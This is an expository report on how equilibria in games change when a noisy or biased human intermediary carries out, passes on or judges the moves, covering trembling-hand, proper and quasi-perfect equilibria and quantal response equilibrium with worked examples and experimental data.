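# Equilibria of games played through noisy or biased human intermediaries

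## Games in which a person carries out, passes on or judges the moves

Standard models in game theory treat choosing a move and making it as a single act. In practice, one person often chooses the move and another carries it out. For example, a doctor prescribes a long course of tablets, but the patient may forget to take them or stop once the symptoms end. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, cite a World Health Organization estimate that long-run adherence to treatment for chronic illness is as low as 50%. A doctor who takes this into account may well prescribe a different drug, since a weaker one that still works when doses are missed can do more good than a stronger one that doesn't.

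In these games, an intermediary carries out, passes on or judges a move that another party chose. The intermediary is a person or a human-like stand-in for one. Firms act through managers, and security services act through guards. In an oversight game, an AI system may have to submit its proposals to a human who can approve or stop them. Game theory offers many guarantees about what players can secure and what they will choose, but the usual proofs assume perfect intermediaries. The question is which of these guarantees still hold when the intermediary makes mistakes, misjudges or wants something else, and how much error makes the others fail.

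### From the intended move to the executed move

A player picks an intended move. The intermediary turns it into an executed move, and the payoffs depend on the executed move alone. The channel is the rule that gives the probability of each executed move for each intended one. With two moves, say showing a coin heads up or tails up, it fits in a small table:

| | Executed: heads | Executed: tails |
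|---|---|---|
| **Intended: heads** | 1 − ε | ε |
| **Intended: tails** | δ | 1 − δ |

The probabilities in each row add up to 1, and execution is perfect when ε and δ are both zero. The expected payoff of intending heads is (1 − ε) times the payoff of heads plus ε times the payoff of tails. A player who knows the table can therefore calculate the expected payoff of each intention and choose accordingly.

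A player's best choice is sometimes to aim at the wrong move. In *Playing through a noisy channel (and knowing it)*, Capitelli and Privitelli (2020) study games in which both players know the channel, including Chomp. Two players take turns breaking pieces off a chocolate bar with one poisoned corner. Choosing a square removes it and everything on the far side of it, and whoever is left with only the poisoned square loses. On a two-by-two bar, the first player wins by breaking off only the square diagonally opposite the poison. The opponent must then take one of the two remaining good squares, and the first player takes the other, leaving only the poisoned square.

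Suppose now that the first player's hand misses with probability ε, and that a miss puts the break at random on one of the other two good squares. Either miss loses the game, so a first player who aims at the winning square wins with probability 1 − ε. If ε is above two-thirds, aiming at one of the losing squares works better, because the break then lands on the winning square with probability ε/2, which is greater than 1 − ε.

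### How intermediaries err, and where they stand

The simplest distortion is a slip at a fixed rate. For example, the intermediary might get the move wrong one time in a hundred, regardless of the stakes. Such slips are noise, meaning random error that is independent from one occasion to the next. A slip that gives every possible move some small probability, whatever the player intended, is called a tremble, the idea behind the economist Reinhard Selten's "trembling hand".

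People tend to take more care when a mistake would have worse consequences. A driver may confuse two equally quick routes every other day but almost never turn the wrong way onto a motorway. The usual formula for errors that become rarer as they lose more payoff is the logit response, which gives each move a probability proportional to exp(λ × its expected payoff), where the precision λ runs from 0 (random choice) to infinity (perfect choice). A fixed table of error probabilities cannot describe such a channel, because the probabilities change with the payoffs, which depend on what the other players do.

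Bias is a consistent lean in the intermediary's goals, beliefs or judgments. Averaging over more trials reduces noise but leaves bias unchanged. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet model a person who follows advice with probability θ and otherwise follows an old habit. If the habit is heads, an intended tails becomes heads with probability 1 − θ, while an intended heads is always played correctly. They cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool's recommendations 71.24% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. Overriding raised profits on products whose sales were growing but lowered them on products in decline. The merchants probably knew things about the newer products that the tool's sales records did not yet contain. So a departure from the intended move is not always a loss, and whether it is one can depend on whose payoff is counted.

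The effect of an intermediary's errors also depends on the intermediary's role. The patient with the tablets is an executor, whose errors change the move itself. A messenger's errors change what someone else learns about the move but not the move itself, as when an envoy garbles the terms of an offer. A judge rules after the move, which may have been in plain view, and the verdict determines the players' payoffs. For a referee who misses one foul in twenty, the rows of the table list what happened on the pitch and the columns list what the referee ruled.

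### The games themselves

*Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009), a standard textbook, illustrates the basic terms with small games. In a common-payoff game, every outcome gives all players the same payoff. For example, two drivers approach each other in a country without traffic rules, and both are fine if they both keep left or both keep right. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, the classic case, each player shows a coin, and player 1 takes both coins if they match, while player 2 takes both if they differ. A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to moves, such as showing heads half the time. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Examples are both drivers keeping left and both penny players showing heads half the time.

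The last term is commitment. A leader binds itself to a move or a mixed strategy, and a follower observes this before choosing. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses the game below, with the leader's payoff first in each cell.

| | Follower: Left | Follower: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader: Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the two choose at the same moment, Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower sees this and plays Left, and each gets 1. If the leader can visibly commit to Down, the follower plays Right and the leader gets 2. The leader can do better still by committing to a mix of the two moves. If it plays Up 49% of the time and Down 51%, the follower narrowly prefers Right, and the leader averages 2.49. By raising the chance of Up towards 50%, the leader can bring its average as close to 2.5 as it likes.

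### What can happen to a guarantee

A guarantee is a statement that is true in equilibrium, either a lower bound on someone's payoff or a claim about which move a player chooses. When the game includes an imperfect intermediary, a guarantee survives if it holds unchanged, degrades if it weakens in proportion to the error, and breaks if it fails at any error rate, however small, or above a specific threshold. In the Chomp game, the first player's certain win degrades to a win with probability 1 − ε. The claim that the first player aims at the far corner survives error rates up to two-thirds and breaks above that.

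In Conitzer's game, a much smaller bias can change the outcome. Suppose the leader commits to playing Up and Down with equal probability. The follower is then indifferent, and the leader gets 2.5 if the follower picks Right and 0.5 if the follower picks Left. If an executor plays Up 51% of the time instead, Left becomes strictly better for the follower, and the leader's payoff drops from 2.5 to 0.51. A leader who expected this bias could have committed to playing Down slightly more often, giving up little payoff. The bias therefore undermines the exact 50–50 commitment and any forecast based on it.

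A messenger can do similar damage without changing the move. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through an example by the economist Kyle Bagwell in which a leader gets 4 without commitment and 5 by committing to a particular move that the follower sees. If the follower learns of the move only through a report that is sometimes wrong, however rarely (say 1 time in 100), there is no equilibrium in which the leader makes the committed move for certain. A follower who was sure of that move would attribute any contrary report to the messenger's error and respond as before, so the leader could secretly switch moves and get 6. There is still an equilibrium in mixed strategies in which the leader makes the committed move with high probability, and Turocy finds that it exists as long as the reports are right at least three-quarters of the time.

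### A bound for zero-sum games

One kind of floor, the security level, never collapses like this. Shoham and Leyton-Brown define it as the highest expected payoff a player can guarantee whatever the others do. In most games an equilibrium may give a player more than this. But by the minimax theorem, every Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives each player exactly their security level, so protecting that level also protects the equilibrium payoff.

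Take a strategy that secures v, and let w be the worst payoff anywhere in the game. An executor carries the strategy out correctly with probability 1 − ε. On those occasions the player averages at least v against any opponent, because that is what securing v means. On the remaining occasions the player gets at least w, because the game contains nothing lower. The expected payoff is therefore at least

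(1 − ε)v + εw = v − ε(v − w).

The loss is at most ε times a fixed quantity, so the guarantee degrades in proportion to the error.

The argument holds whether the failures are random, the result of an old habit, or sabotage. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, model unreliable control as the malicious case, in which an adversary takes over with a fixed probability and performs the worst possible action. The bound covers this case, and even an opponent who knows in advance on which rounds the executor will fail. It does require the chance of failure to be the same whichever move the strategy calls for. If the executor fails more often on the most valuable moves, the loss can be somewhat larger. The best payoff in the game then replaces v inside the bracket and ε becomes the average failure rate, but the loss is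 still proportional to ε.

In matching pennies with a stake of one penny, v is 0 and w is −1, so an executor who fails one time in ten can cost player 1 at most a tenth of a penny per round on average. The loss reaches this bound if the executor shows heads at every failure and player 1 intends a half-and-half mix. The executed mix is then 55% heads, and player 2 exploits it by always playing tails. A player who knows the executor's error probabilities can often do better than the bound. Here, player 1 can restore the half-and-half mix and avoid the loss by calling for heads only four times in nine. If the executor turns heads into tails as often as tails into heads, the errors cancel and player 1 gets the equilibrium payoff without adjusting.

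In longer games ε has to cover the whole strategy. A plan of twenty moves, each with an independent 1% chance of going wrong, has about an 18% chance of at least one error. The distance from v to w can also be very large. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a planning problem without an opponent, in which a practitioner can start a new treatment that brings a one-off bonus of 0.1 and then, with the right follow-up, a steady payoff of 1 per period. The practitioner's habitual follow-up leads instead to a permanent loss of 1 per period. That habit does no harm under the old practice, which never starts the new treatment and reaches the same steady payoff by another route. If each period counts half as much as the one before, recommending the new treatment beats the old practice only when the practitioner follows the advice more than 95% of the time. The more the future counts, the closer that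 threshold comes to 100%. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any adherence level strictly between 0 and 100%, there are problems of this kind in which the plan that would be best if followed perfectly does worse than the old practice by an arbitrarily large amount.

When a guarantee depends on what the other side expects, a small error can change the payoff sharply, because it can change the other side's best reply. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that when payoffs are drawn at random and the leader's optimal commitment requires a mixed strategy, the follower has, with probability one, another reply that is equally good for the follower but worse for the leader. No such reply exists in zero-sum games.

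## Rare slips and empty threats in the entry game

A firm is deciding whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. If the incumbent responds to entry with a price war, both firms lose money. If it accommodates the entrant, both make a profit, though the incumbent earns less than it did alone. The entrant's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Incumbent: Fight | Incumbent: Accommodate |
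|---|---|---|
| **Entrant: Stay out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Entrant: Enter** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

In one Nash equilibrium, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates. In another, the incumbent plans to fight, and the entrant stays out because it expects to lose 1 by entering. The incumbent then gets 2 and has no reason to change its plan, which affects its payoff only if the entrant enters. But the threat to fight is empty, because an incumbent that actually faced entry would get 1 by accommodating and −1 by fighting.

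Suppose the entrant's staff enter the market by mistake with probability ε when the entrant intends to stay out. An incumbent that plans to fight then expects 2(1 − ε) − ε = 2 − 3ε. One that plans to accommodate expects 2(1 − ε) + ε = 2 − ε, which is better by 2ε for any ε above zero. An entrant who works this out will enter on purpose, so the guarantee no longer holds and the incumbent's payoff falls from 2 to about 1.

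The other equilibrium holds even when mistakes are fairly common. If the incumbent's sales staff start a price war by mistake with probability δ, the expected payoff from entering is (1 − δ) − δ = 1 − 2δ, so entering is better than staying out as long as δ is below one-half.

### Selten's definition

In 1965 Selten proposed a way to exclude empty threats without using slips. A subgame is a part of a game that the players could play as a game in its own right, and a subgame perfect equilibrium has to be a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. The incumbent's decision after entry is itself a subgame, and fighting is the wrong choice in it.

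Subgame perfection works less well when players can't tell exactly what has happened. Hillas and Kohlberg (2002) give an example in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* that fits the entry story. The entrant has two ways into the market, and the incumbent sees the entry but not the route. Fighting is a mistake on either route. But because the incumbent can't tell the routes apart, its decision no longer starts a subgame, so subgame perfection doesn't exclude the threat to fight.

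Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, conceded that his earlier use of the word "perfect" had been premature and offered a new definition based on slips. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic equilibrium*, sets it out as follows. Whenever a player has to move, there is a small probability ε of "momentary insanity". If it strikes, some unspecified psychological mechanism picks the move, and every available move c has a positive probability σ(c) of being the one. A player who intends c with probability s(c) therefore plays it with probability

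(1 − ε)s(c) + εσ(c).

The slips are independent, and ε and σ can differ between decisions. Adding the slips to the original game produces a perturbed game. Every executed strategy is then totally mixed, meaning every move has positive probability, so play can reach every part of the game. In an equilibrium of the perturbed game, each player intends the best available move at every decision, taking all the slips into account.

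A set of strategies is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium of the original game if some series of perturbed games, with slip probabilities shrinking to zero, has equilibria that approach it. Selten proved that every finite game has at least one, provided that the players remember what they once knew and did. In the entry game, the incumbent intends to accommodate however rare the slips are, so no such series of equilibria can approach the plan to fight.

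The errors in this channel don't depend on the intended move, unlike those in the Chomp example. The player's intention affects only the first term, so at any single decision it is right to aim for the move with the highest expected payoff.

### Slips in single moves and slips in whole plans

Game theorists describe a game either as a tree of successive moves (the extensive form) or as a table of complete plans (the normal form). Slips can have different effects in the two forms. In an example from van Damme, with one payoff set to 2 here, player 1 can stay out or enter. After entry, player 1 chooses Top or Bottom, and player 2 chooses Left or Right without seeing player 1's choice.

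| | Player 2: Left | Player 2: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Enter, then Top** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Enter, then Bottom** | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |

After entering, player 1 always does better with Top. If slips affect single moves, a player 1 who enters by mistake will still intend Top at the next decision and will rarely slip again. Player 2 therefore chooses Left, and player 1 enters on purpose to get 3. If slips affect whole plans, "enter, then Bottom" is a single slip, and it may be more common than "enter, then Top". Player 2 would then choose Right, and player 1 would stay out. So "stay out" can be perfect in the normal form although it isn't even subgame perfect in the tree.

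Whether to model errors in single moves or in whole plans depends on how the intermediary errs. A clerk who receives one instruction at a time makes mistakes in single moves, while a courier who delivers the wrong sealed envelope gets a whole plan wrong. Selten modeled errors in single moves, using an "agent normal form" that treats each decision as made by a separate agent who shares the player's payoff.

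David Kreps and Robert Wilson used slips more sparingly in 1982. Their sequential equilibrium pairs strategies with beliefs, at every decision, about how play got there. Each player's strategy must be best given those beliefs. The ordinary rule for updating probabilities would require dividing by zero at a decision that play should never reach, so Kreps and Wilson calculate beliefs from totally mixed strategies and let the slips shrink to zero.

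A perfect equilibrium requires moves to be best against the small slips as well as in the limit, while a sequential equilibrium requires this only in the limit. Every perfect equilibrium is therefore sequential, and van Damme notes that every sequential equilibrium is subgame perfect. Perfect and sequential equilibria can differ if both firms in the entry game submit sealed plans simultaneously. The empty threat is then part of a sequential equilibrium, because planning to fight doesn't lower the incumbent's payoff if the entrant stays out, but it isn't part of a perfect one, because planning to fight is weakly dominated, meaning it is never better than planning to accommodate and is sometimes worse. Such cases depend on exact ties between payoffs. Pimienta and Shen, in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, conclude that the two concepts coincide in generic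 games, meaning for all but exceptional payoffs.

### Costly slips

Selten's definition allows a disastrous slip to be more common than a harmless one. Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, defined a narrower class, the proper equilibria. If one strategy is worse for a player than another, the player may use the worse one at most ε times as often as the better one, and ε again shrinks to zero.

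A variant of matching pennies shows the effect. Player 1 hides a penny heads up or tails up. Player 2 wins it by guessing correctly, but can also grab it without guessing. Player 2 will grab, so how player 1 hides the penny matters only if player 2 slips. Every way of hiding it is part of a perfect equilibrium. Suppose player 1 hides it heads up 90% of the time. Compared with grabbing, guessing heads loses player 2 a tenth of a penny on average, and guessing tails loses nine-tenths. In a proper equilibrium, player 2's rare slips would then almost all be guesses of heads, so player 1 would do better to hide the penny tails up. The same reasoning rules out every other uneven mix, so only a half-and-half mix is proper.

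The same reasoning excludes "stay out" in van Damme's game. Entering and playing Bottom is always worse for player 1 than entering and playing Top, so it must be far rarer, and player 2 therefore chooses Left. More generally, van Damme reports that a proper equilibrium of a table of plans leads to a sequential equilibrium outcome in every game tree that has that table.

Myerson's condition is much stronger than the plausible idea that people take more care to avoid worse mistakes. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 2*, objects that extra effort should make worse mistakes less likely, but not infinitely less likely. A logit response, for example, makes them rarer by a finite factor.

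### Whether to allow for one's own slips

In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, which van Damme introduced in 1984, players allow for other players' future slips but not their own. Mertens (1995), in *Two examples of strategic equilibrium*, argued that this may be the better concept. His main example is a voting game, for which Hillas and Kohlberg supply payoffs. Two players vote on which of them should make a decision. The right decision gives each player 10. A wrong one gives 0 to the player who made it and 1 to the other. If both vote for the same player, that player decides. If each votes for the other, the right decision is automatic, and if each votes for themselves, a coin toss settles who decides.

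A player who is sure of deciding correctly can't lose by voting for themselves. If the other player also votes for themselves, the coin toss halves the chance that the other player decides and makes a mistake. If the other player votes for the first, the right decision follows either way. So voting for themselves and deciding correctly is a dominant strategy for each player.

Suppose that each player would decide wrongly 1% of the time. Giving way is worth 9.91 and insisting 9.905 against someone who votes for themselves. Against someone who votes for the other player, giving way is worth 10 and insisting 9.9. In Selten's perturbed games, at least one player is at least as likely to slip as the other, and that player votes for the other. So no perfect equilibrium of the tree has both players using their dominant strategies, but the quasi-perfect equilibrium does. Mertens found it ironic that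 the concept named "quasi" was the superior one.

Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, point out that quasi-perfect equilibrium allows players to take pointless risks. If a single player can take a payoff of 1 now or wait and then choose between 1 and 0, waiting is quasi-perfect even though the player could later choose 0 by mistake. They propose a compromise in which players consider their own future slips but treat them as infinitely less likely than everyone else's combined. The player in this example then takes the 1 immediately, and in general players still avoid weakly dominated plans.

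The disagreement is partly about what a slip represents. Hillas and Kohlberg distinguish real mistakes from slight uncertainty about what the other players will do. A player can be uncertain about others without doubting themselves, which favours the quasi-perfect version. But if an unreliable person carries out the moves, the mistakes are real, and the player has no reason to ignore those on their own side. If a player's assistant gets the later choice wrong one time in ten, waiting is worth only 0.9. In the voting game, a player with such an assistant has a good reason to hand the decision over.

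Allowing for an opponent's mistakes has a practical use in zero-sum games. In *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game*, Miltersen and Sørensen (2007) discuss programs that play poker by calculating equilibrium strategies. They quote Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer's observation about a player who is sure of winning $1 against a perfect opponent. If the opponent blunders and offers a chance to win $10,000, an equilibrium strategy may still collect only the guaranteed $1. A quasi-perfect equilibrium excludes weakly dominated strategies like this one, and Miltersen and Sørensen show how to compute such an equilibrium for any two-player game in which the players remember what they have done and learned.

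### Patterns of slips and finite error rates

A perfect equilibrium only has to withstand at least one pattern of vanishingly rare slips. Wolitzky gives a game in which no equilibrium withstands every pattern. Player 1 has one move that is best whatever player 2 does, and when player 1 makes it, player 2 gets 2 from either Left or Right. Player 1 can slip in two ways, one that makes Left better for player 2 and one that makes Right better. Player 2's choice depends on which slip is more common, and that choice determines whether player 1 gets 3 or 2. Both outcomes arise in perfect equilibria, and the payoffs alone give no reason to prefer either.

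Proper equilibrium reduces this freedom, but the result can depend on how the analyst lists the options. In another of Wolitzky's examples, player 1 can choose A, B or a safe exit that gives both players 2. If both choose A, each gets 3; if both choose B, each gets 1; and if they differ, each gets 0. Exiting while player 2 plans B is proper, because against B player 1 loses less by slipping to B than by slipping to A. This changes if the analyst adds a fourth option, a lottery that exits two-thirds of the time and plays A otherwise, even though player 1 could already do the same by rolling a die. Against B, the lottery gives player 1 an average of 4/3, more than the 1 from playing B, so slips into the lottery must be far more common than slips to B. A third of those slips lead to A, so player 2 should plan A, and the exit is no longer proper.

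Strict equilibria don't have this weakness. In a strict equilibrium, each player's strategy is the only best reply to the others, so any change makes that player worse off. Wolitzky notes that every strict equilibrium withstands all patterns of sufficiently small slips. How small depends on the payoffs. Suppose a player's intended move beats the alternative by g when the others execute their moves correctly, and is worse by at most L when they don't. If the others go wrong with probability ε, the intended move remains better as long as (1 − ε)g > εL, or

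ε < g/(g + L).

In the entry game, entering against an incumbent who means to accommodate has g = 1 and L = 1, which gives the limit of one-half found earlier. If the entrant lost 30 instead of 1 in a price war, the limit would be 1/31, or about 3.2%. "Enter, accommodate" would still be strict, and therefore perfect and proper, but those tests only consider errors that become vanishingly rare. If the incumbent's staff started a price war by mistake 5% of the time, entering would be worth 0.95 − 1.5 = −0.55, and the entrant would stay out.

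Defenders of the approach can reply that the slips are meant to test a plan, not to forecast play. They give every decision some chance of mattering, which reveals whether a player would want to carry out the plan when the time came. Van Damme describes Selten's method as treating complete rationality as the limit of incomplete rationality. The game theorist Robert Aumann went further and wrote that "True rationality requires 'noise'". Hillas and Kohlberg disagree. They think games can be analysed without any mistakes, and that such an analysis is more general because known error probabilities can be written into the game. For an intermediary with a measured error rate of 5%, the better method is to include that rate in the channel and find the equilibria of the resulting game.

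According to van Damme, Selten concluded from a chain store example that a theory of perfect rationality may have limited relevance for actual behaviour. In the example, the store faces a possible entrant in one town after another. It should accommodate the entrant in the last town, since there are no later entrants to deter. The same then applies to the town before, and so on back to the first. Most people nevertheless expect the store to fight early on to scare off later entrants.

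Later models of the chain store add a tiny probability that it prefers fighting. While many towns remain, even a store without this preference then fights as if it had it, and entrants stay away. This small chance of bias on the incumbent's side restores the threat that a little noise on the entrant's side destroys in the single entry game. So the case against empty threats depends on treating unexpected moves as random slips. According to Hillas and Kohlberg, if an unexpected move can instead mean that the game was not as described, any Nash equilibrium can hold, including the one with the empty threat.

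### Safeguards that depend on a threat

Many safeguards resemble the incumbent's plan to fight. A regulator may threaten to close a hospital that breaks safety rules, even though closing it would harm the patients the rules protect. As long as the hospital complies, the regulator doesn't have to carry out the threat, and nobody finds out whether it would. An accidental breach forces the regulator to decide whether to close the hospital. If the hospital expects leniency after a breach, the threat gives it no reason to comply.

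A related problem arises in mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with writing rules to produce desired outcomes. Wolitzky explains that designers can achieve more goals if they assume subgame perfect play, because threats that nobody expects to carry out can eliminate unwanted equilibria. But Philippe Aghion and colleagues showed in 2012 that small doubts about the players' preferences undo much of this gain. Any goal that can still be achieved reliably in sequential equilibrium must be monotonic, meaning that an outcome that meets the goal continues to meet it when preferences change, as long as it hasn't fallen in anyone's ranking.

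A threat is more dependable if carrying it out is in the threatener's interest. Suppose the incumbent posts a bond of 3 that it loses if it decides to accommodate. After entry, its payoff is −1 from fighting and −2 from accommodating, so it prefers to fight. The entrant stays out, and if it enters by mistake with probability ε, the incumbent's payoff is 2 − 3ε. The guarantee now weakens in proportion to the entrant's error rate, whereas without the bond it broke at once. It still depends on the incumbent's staff. If they fail to start the price war more than half the time, entry is profitable again.

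## Errors that depend on the stakes in matching pennies

The staff in the entry game start price wars by mistake at a fixed rate, whether a war would cost the firm a little or ruin it. With a logit response, the costlier mistake is rarer. If one of two moves is better by d in expected payoff, a person with precision λ chooses it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−λd)).

At λ = 1, the person chooses the better move 73% of the time if it is better by 1, and 98% if it is better by 4. If the moves are equally good, the person picks each half the time.

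Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace such formulas to psychologists who asked people to compare two lights or two sounds and found that their answers were more random when the difference was small. The value of λ depends on the unit of payoff, so if the payoffs are in cents instead of dollars, λ must be a hundred times smaller to describe the same behaviour.

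In a game, each player's expected payoffs depend on how often the others err. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced an equilibrium concept that accounts for this, the quantal response equilibrium (QRE). Every player errs and knows how often the others err, and each player's move probabilities are a noisy response to the other players' probabilities. A QRE is a fixed point, meaning that putting the probabilities into the response formula returns the same probabilities. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that one always exists.

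### A lopsided game

The economist Jack Ochs tested this version of matching pennies in an experiment in 1995. Row's payoff comes first.

| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Up** | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row: Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, Column plays Left 10% of the time, which makes Up and Down both worth 0.9 to Row. Row plays Up half the time, which makes Left and Right both worth 0.5 to Column. So Row's prize of 9 affects how Column plays but not how Row plays.

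Now suppose both players choose by logit response with λ = 1. If Column plays Left 10% of the time, Row is indifferent and plays Up half the time. But then Column is indifferent too and plays Left half the time instead of 10%. Up is then worth 4.5 to Row and Down only 0.5, so Row plays Up 98% of the time. Repeating these steps gives the following sequence.

| Step | Column plays Left | Row responds with Up |
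|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 98% |
| 3 | 28% | 85% |
| 4 | 33% | 91% |
| 5 | 31% | 89% |

The numbers settle at about 89% Up and 31% Left, which is the QRE. This method doesn't always work. At λ = 2, the steps never reach the fixed point at about 86% Up and 19% Left, and Column's play keeps swinging between about 12% and 40% Left. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, warns against the method for this kind of work. His software starts from λ = 0, where everyone chooses at random, and follows the equilibrium as λ rises.

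Row's play moves so far from 50% because Column needs a reason to avoid Left. In the Nash equilibrium, Column plays Left only 10% of the time although Left is just as good as Right. A logit player plays equally good actions equally often, so Column will favour Right only if it has the higher expected payoff, which happens only if Row plays Up more than half the time.

Row's own errors don't have this effect. If Row errs and Column doesn't, the Nash equilibrium doesn't change, because Row is indifferent there and an indifferent logit player chooses each action half the time, which is also Row's Nash strategy. If Column errs and Row doesn't, and Column's λ is above 2.2, Column still plays Left exactly 10% of the time, while Row plays Up with probability about 1/2 + 1.1/λ, which is 72% at λ = 5. Someone who compared the two players with the Nash prediction would wrongly conclude that Row was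 making mistakes and Column was playing perfectly.

Row therefore plays Up more than half the time, by a margin that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/λ. Neither player is worse off as a result in this game. At λ = 1, Row averages 2.59 instead of 0.9, because Column lets Row win the 9 more often. Column averages 0.65 instead of 0.5, because Row is easier to beat when leaning towards Up.

### As the errors vanish

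McKelvey and Palfrey proved that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the errors go to zero. In generic games, the path that starts from random play at λ = 0 leads to exactly one Nash equilibrium, so the logit response can also be used to select one when a game has several.

In the entry game, the path leads to entry and accommodation. At λ = 0, each firm picks each move half the time. At any higher λ, the entrant still enters some of the time, so accommodating is again the better plan and the incumbent fights less than half the time. Entry is then profitable on average, so the entrant enters more than half the time. As λ grows, both firms make these choices more often. No logit equilibrium at any λ is close to the equilibrium in which the empty threat keeps the entrant out.

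Exact ties can prevent a unique selection. Suppose two approaching drivers each get 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 if they don't. Choosing a side at random is a logit equilibrium at every λ. Once λ passes 2, there are also equilibria in which both mostly keep left or both mostly keep right, and the payoffs favour neither. If keeping left were worth 1.1, both drivers would lean left from the start and the path would end with both keeping left.

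### Errors at several decisions

McKelvey and Palfrey extended quantal response equilibrium to game trees in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998). Their agent quantal response equilibrium follows Selten in treating each decision as made by a separate agent, so players allow for their own later errors as well as other players'.

Under a logit response, two descriptions of the same choice can lead to different predictions. Suppose someone is indifferent between going by car and going by bus, and there are two identical buses. If they choose from a list of the car and the two buses, they pick each with probability one third, so they take a bus two-thirds of the time. If they first choose between car and bus and then pick a bus, they take a bus half the time. The layout of the instructions therefore affects how an intermediary who errs this way will act.

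Small errors can also build up over a sequence of decisions. In the centipede game, players A and B take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing sum. If A takes at once, A gets $4 and B gets $1. If A passes and B takes, A gets $2 and B gets $8. If both pass, A can take $16 at a third stage, leaving B $4. With perfect players and a known last stage, A takes at once, because each player expects the other to take next. But if B passes by mistake with probability x, passing is worth at least 2 + 14x dollars to A, which is more than the $4 from taking at once if x is above one-seventh. For a logit player B who expects A to take at the third stage, x is above one-seventh if λ is below about 0.45 per dollar.

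Goeree and colleagues report in their 2018 primer that fewer than 10% of players in experiments take at the first stage. With thousands of dollars at stake, people more often take early, but they still don't all take immediately. Both findings fit errors that depend on the stakes, although people might also pass because they want to be generous.

### Fitting the model to experiments

Ochs also ran the lopsided game with 4 in place of 9, which changes the Nash prediction to 50% Up and 20% Left. Sixteen people played each version. They kept the same roles for more than fifty rounds, faced random opponents and earned lottery tickets instead of money. McKelvey and Palfrey estimated the λ that made the observed choices most likely. Turocy reproduces their estimates, with payoffs converted to 1982 US cents.

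| Rounds | Observed Up, Left | Fitted Up, Left | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7%, 36.6% | 61.6%, 38.3% | 1.85 |
| 17–32 | 57.3%, 39.3% | 61.0%, 40.5% | 1.57 |
| 33–48 | 61.0%, 30.2% | 61.4%, 30.1% | 3.31 |
| 49–52 | 45.5%, 28.5% | 50.0%, 20.0% | effectively infinite |

The fit is very good in rounds 33 to 48. In the last four rounds, both Row and Column chose their worse move more often than their better one, given what the other side was doing. No λ can produce that pattern. The estimated λ is infinite because the Nash equilibrium is the nearest point the model can reach, not because the players had learned to play perfectly. Turocy also tries a quicker method, which takes the observed choices as given and estimates how strongly each player responded to the resulting payoffs. For the same four rounds, it gives a λ of 0, which means random choice.

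McKelvey and Palfrey also estimated a λ of about 1.3 for Barry O'Neill's game, which has four moves per player, and about 0.25 for Amnon Rapoport and Richard Boebel's game, which has five. Such estimates need a lot of data. When Turocy simulated 100 experiments of 50 plays each with a true λ of 1.5, the estimates ranged from 0 to 5.2.

A later experiment by McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber used the 9-to-1 game with prizes of 90 and 10 cents. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) lists the results of the experiment's six sessions, which average 64% Up and 23% Left. Both averages differ from the Nash prediction in the direction QRE implies, but no single λ produces both. With 10 cents counted as one unit, a λ of about 1.6 gives 23% Left but 88% Up, and a λ of about 7.5 gives 64% Up but only 11% Left. Row players respond to the large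 prize less than the model predicts.

Goeree and colleagues attribute the errors to risk aversion, meaning that people value winning 90 cents less than nine times as much as winning 10 cents. Risk aversion is a bias in this report's terms, not noise. They tested this explanation with another game, in which each player has a safe move that pays 160 or 200 cents and a risky one that pays 10 or 370.

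| | Column: Left (safe) | Column: Right (risky) |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Up (safe)** | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| **Row: Down (risky)** | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

If the players care only about average winnings, Column must play Right at least half the time in any QRE in which better moves are more likely than worse ones. If Column played Right less often, Down would pay Row more than Up, so Row would mostly play Down. Right would then pay Column more than Left, so Column would mostly play Right, a contradiction. In the experiment, Column played Right only 35% of the time overall and less than half the time in all six sessions. Adding risk aversion brings the prediction close to the results. The estimated degree of risk aversion is nearly the same in this game, Ochs's games and those of McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber, which makes it less likely that the extra parameter only corrects a poor fit in one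 game.

Risk aversion may also explain why higher stakes sometimes have so little effect on play. When McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber multiplied Row's payoffs by four, the share of Up fell from 63% to 59%, and Column's play hardly changed. With a fixed λ and no risk aversion, Row should have become more precise. Goeree and colleagues calculate that higher payoffs increase both precision and risk aversion, and that these two effects almost cancel here.

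### Could any result count against QRE?

QRE can also be described as a theory of misjudged payoffs. Each player adds a random error to the expected payoff of each move and picks the move that looks best. One distribution of errors gives the logit response, but McKelvey and Palfrey's general definition allows many others.

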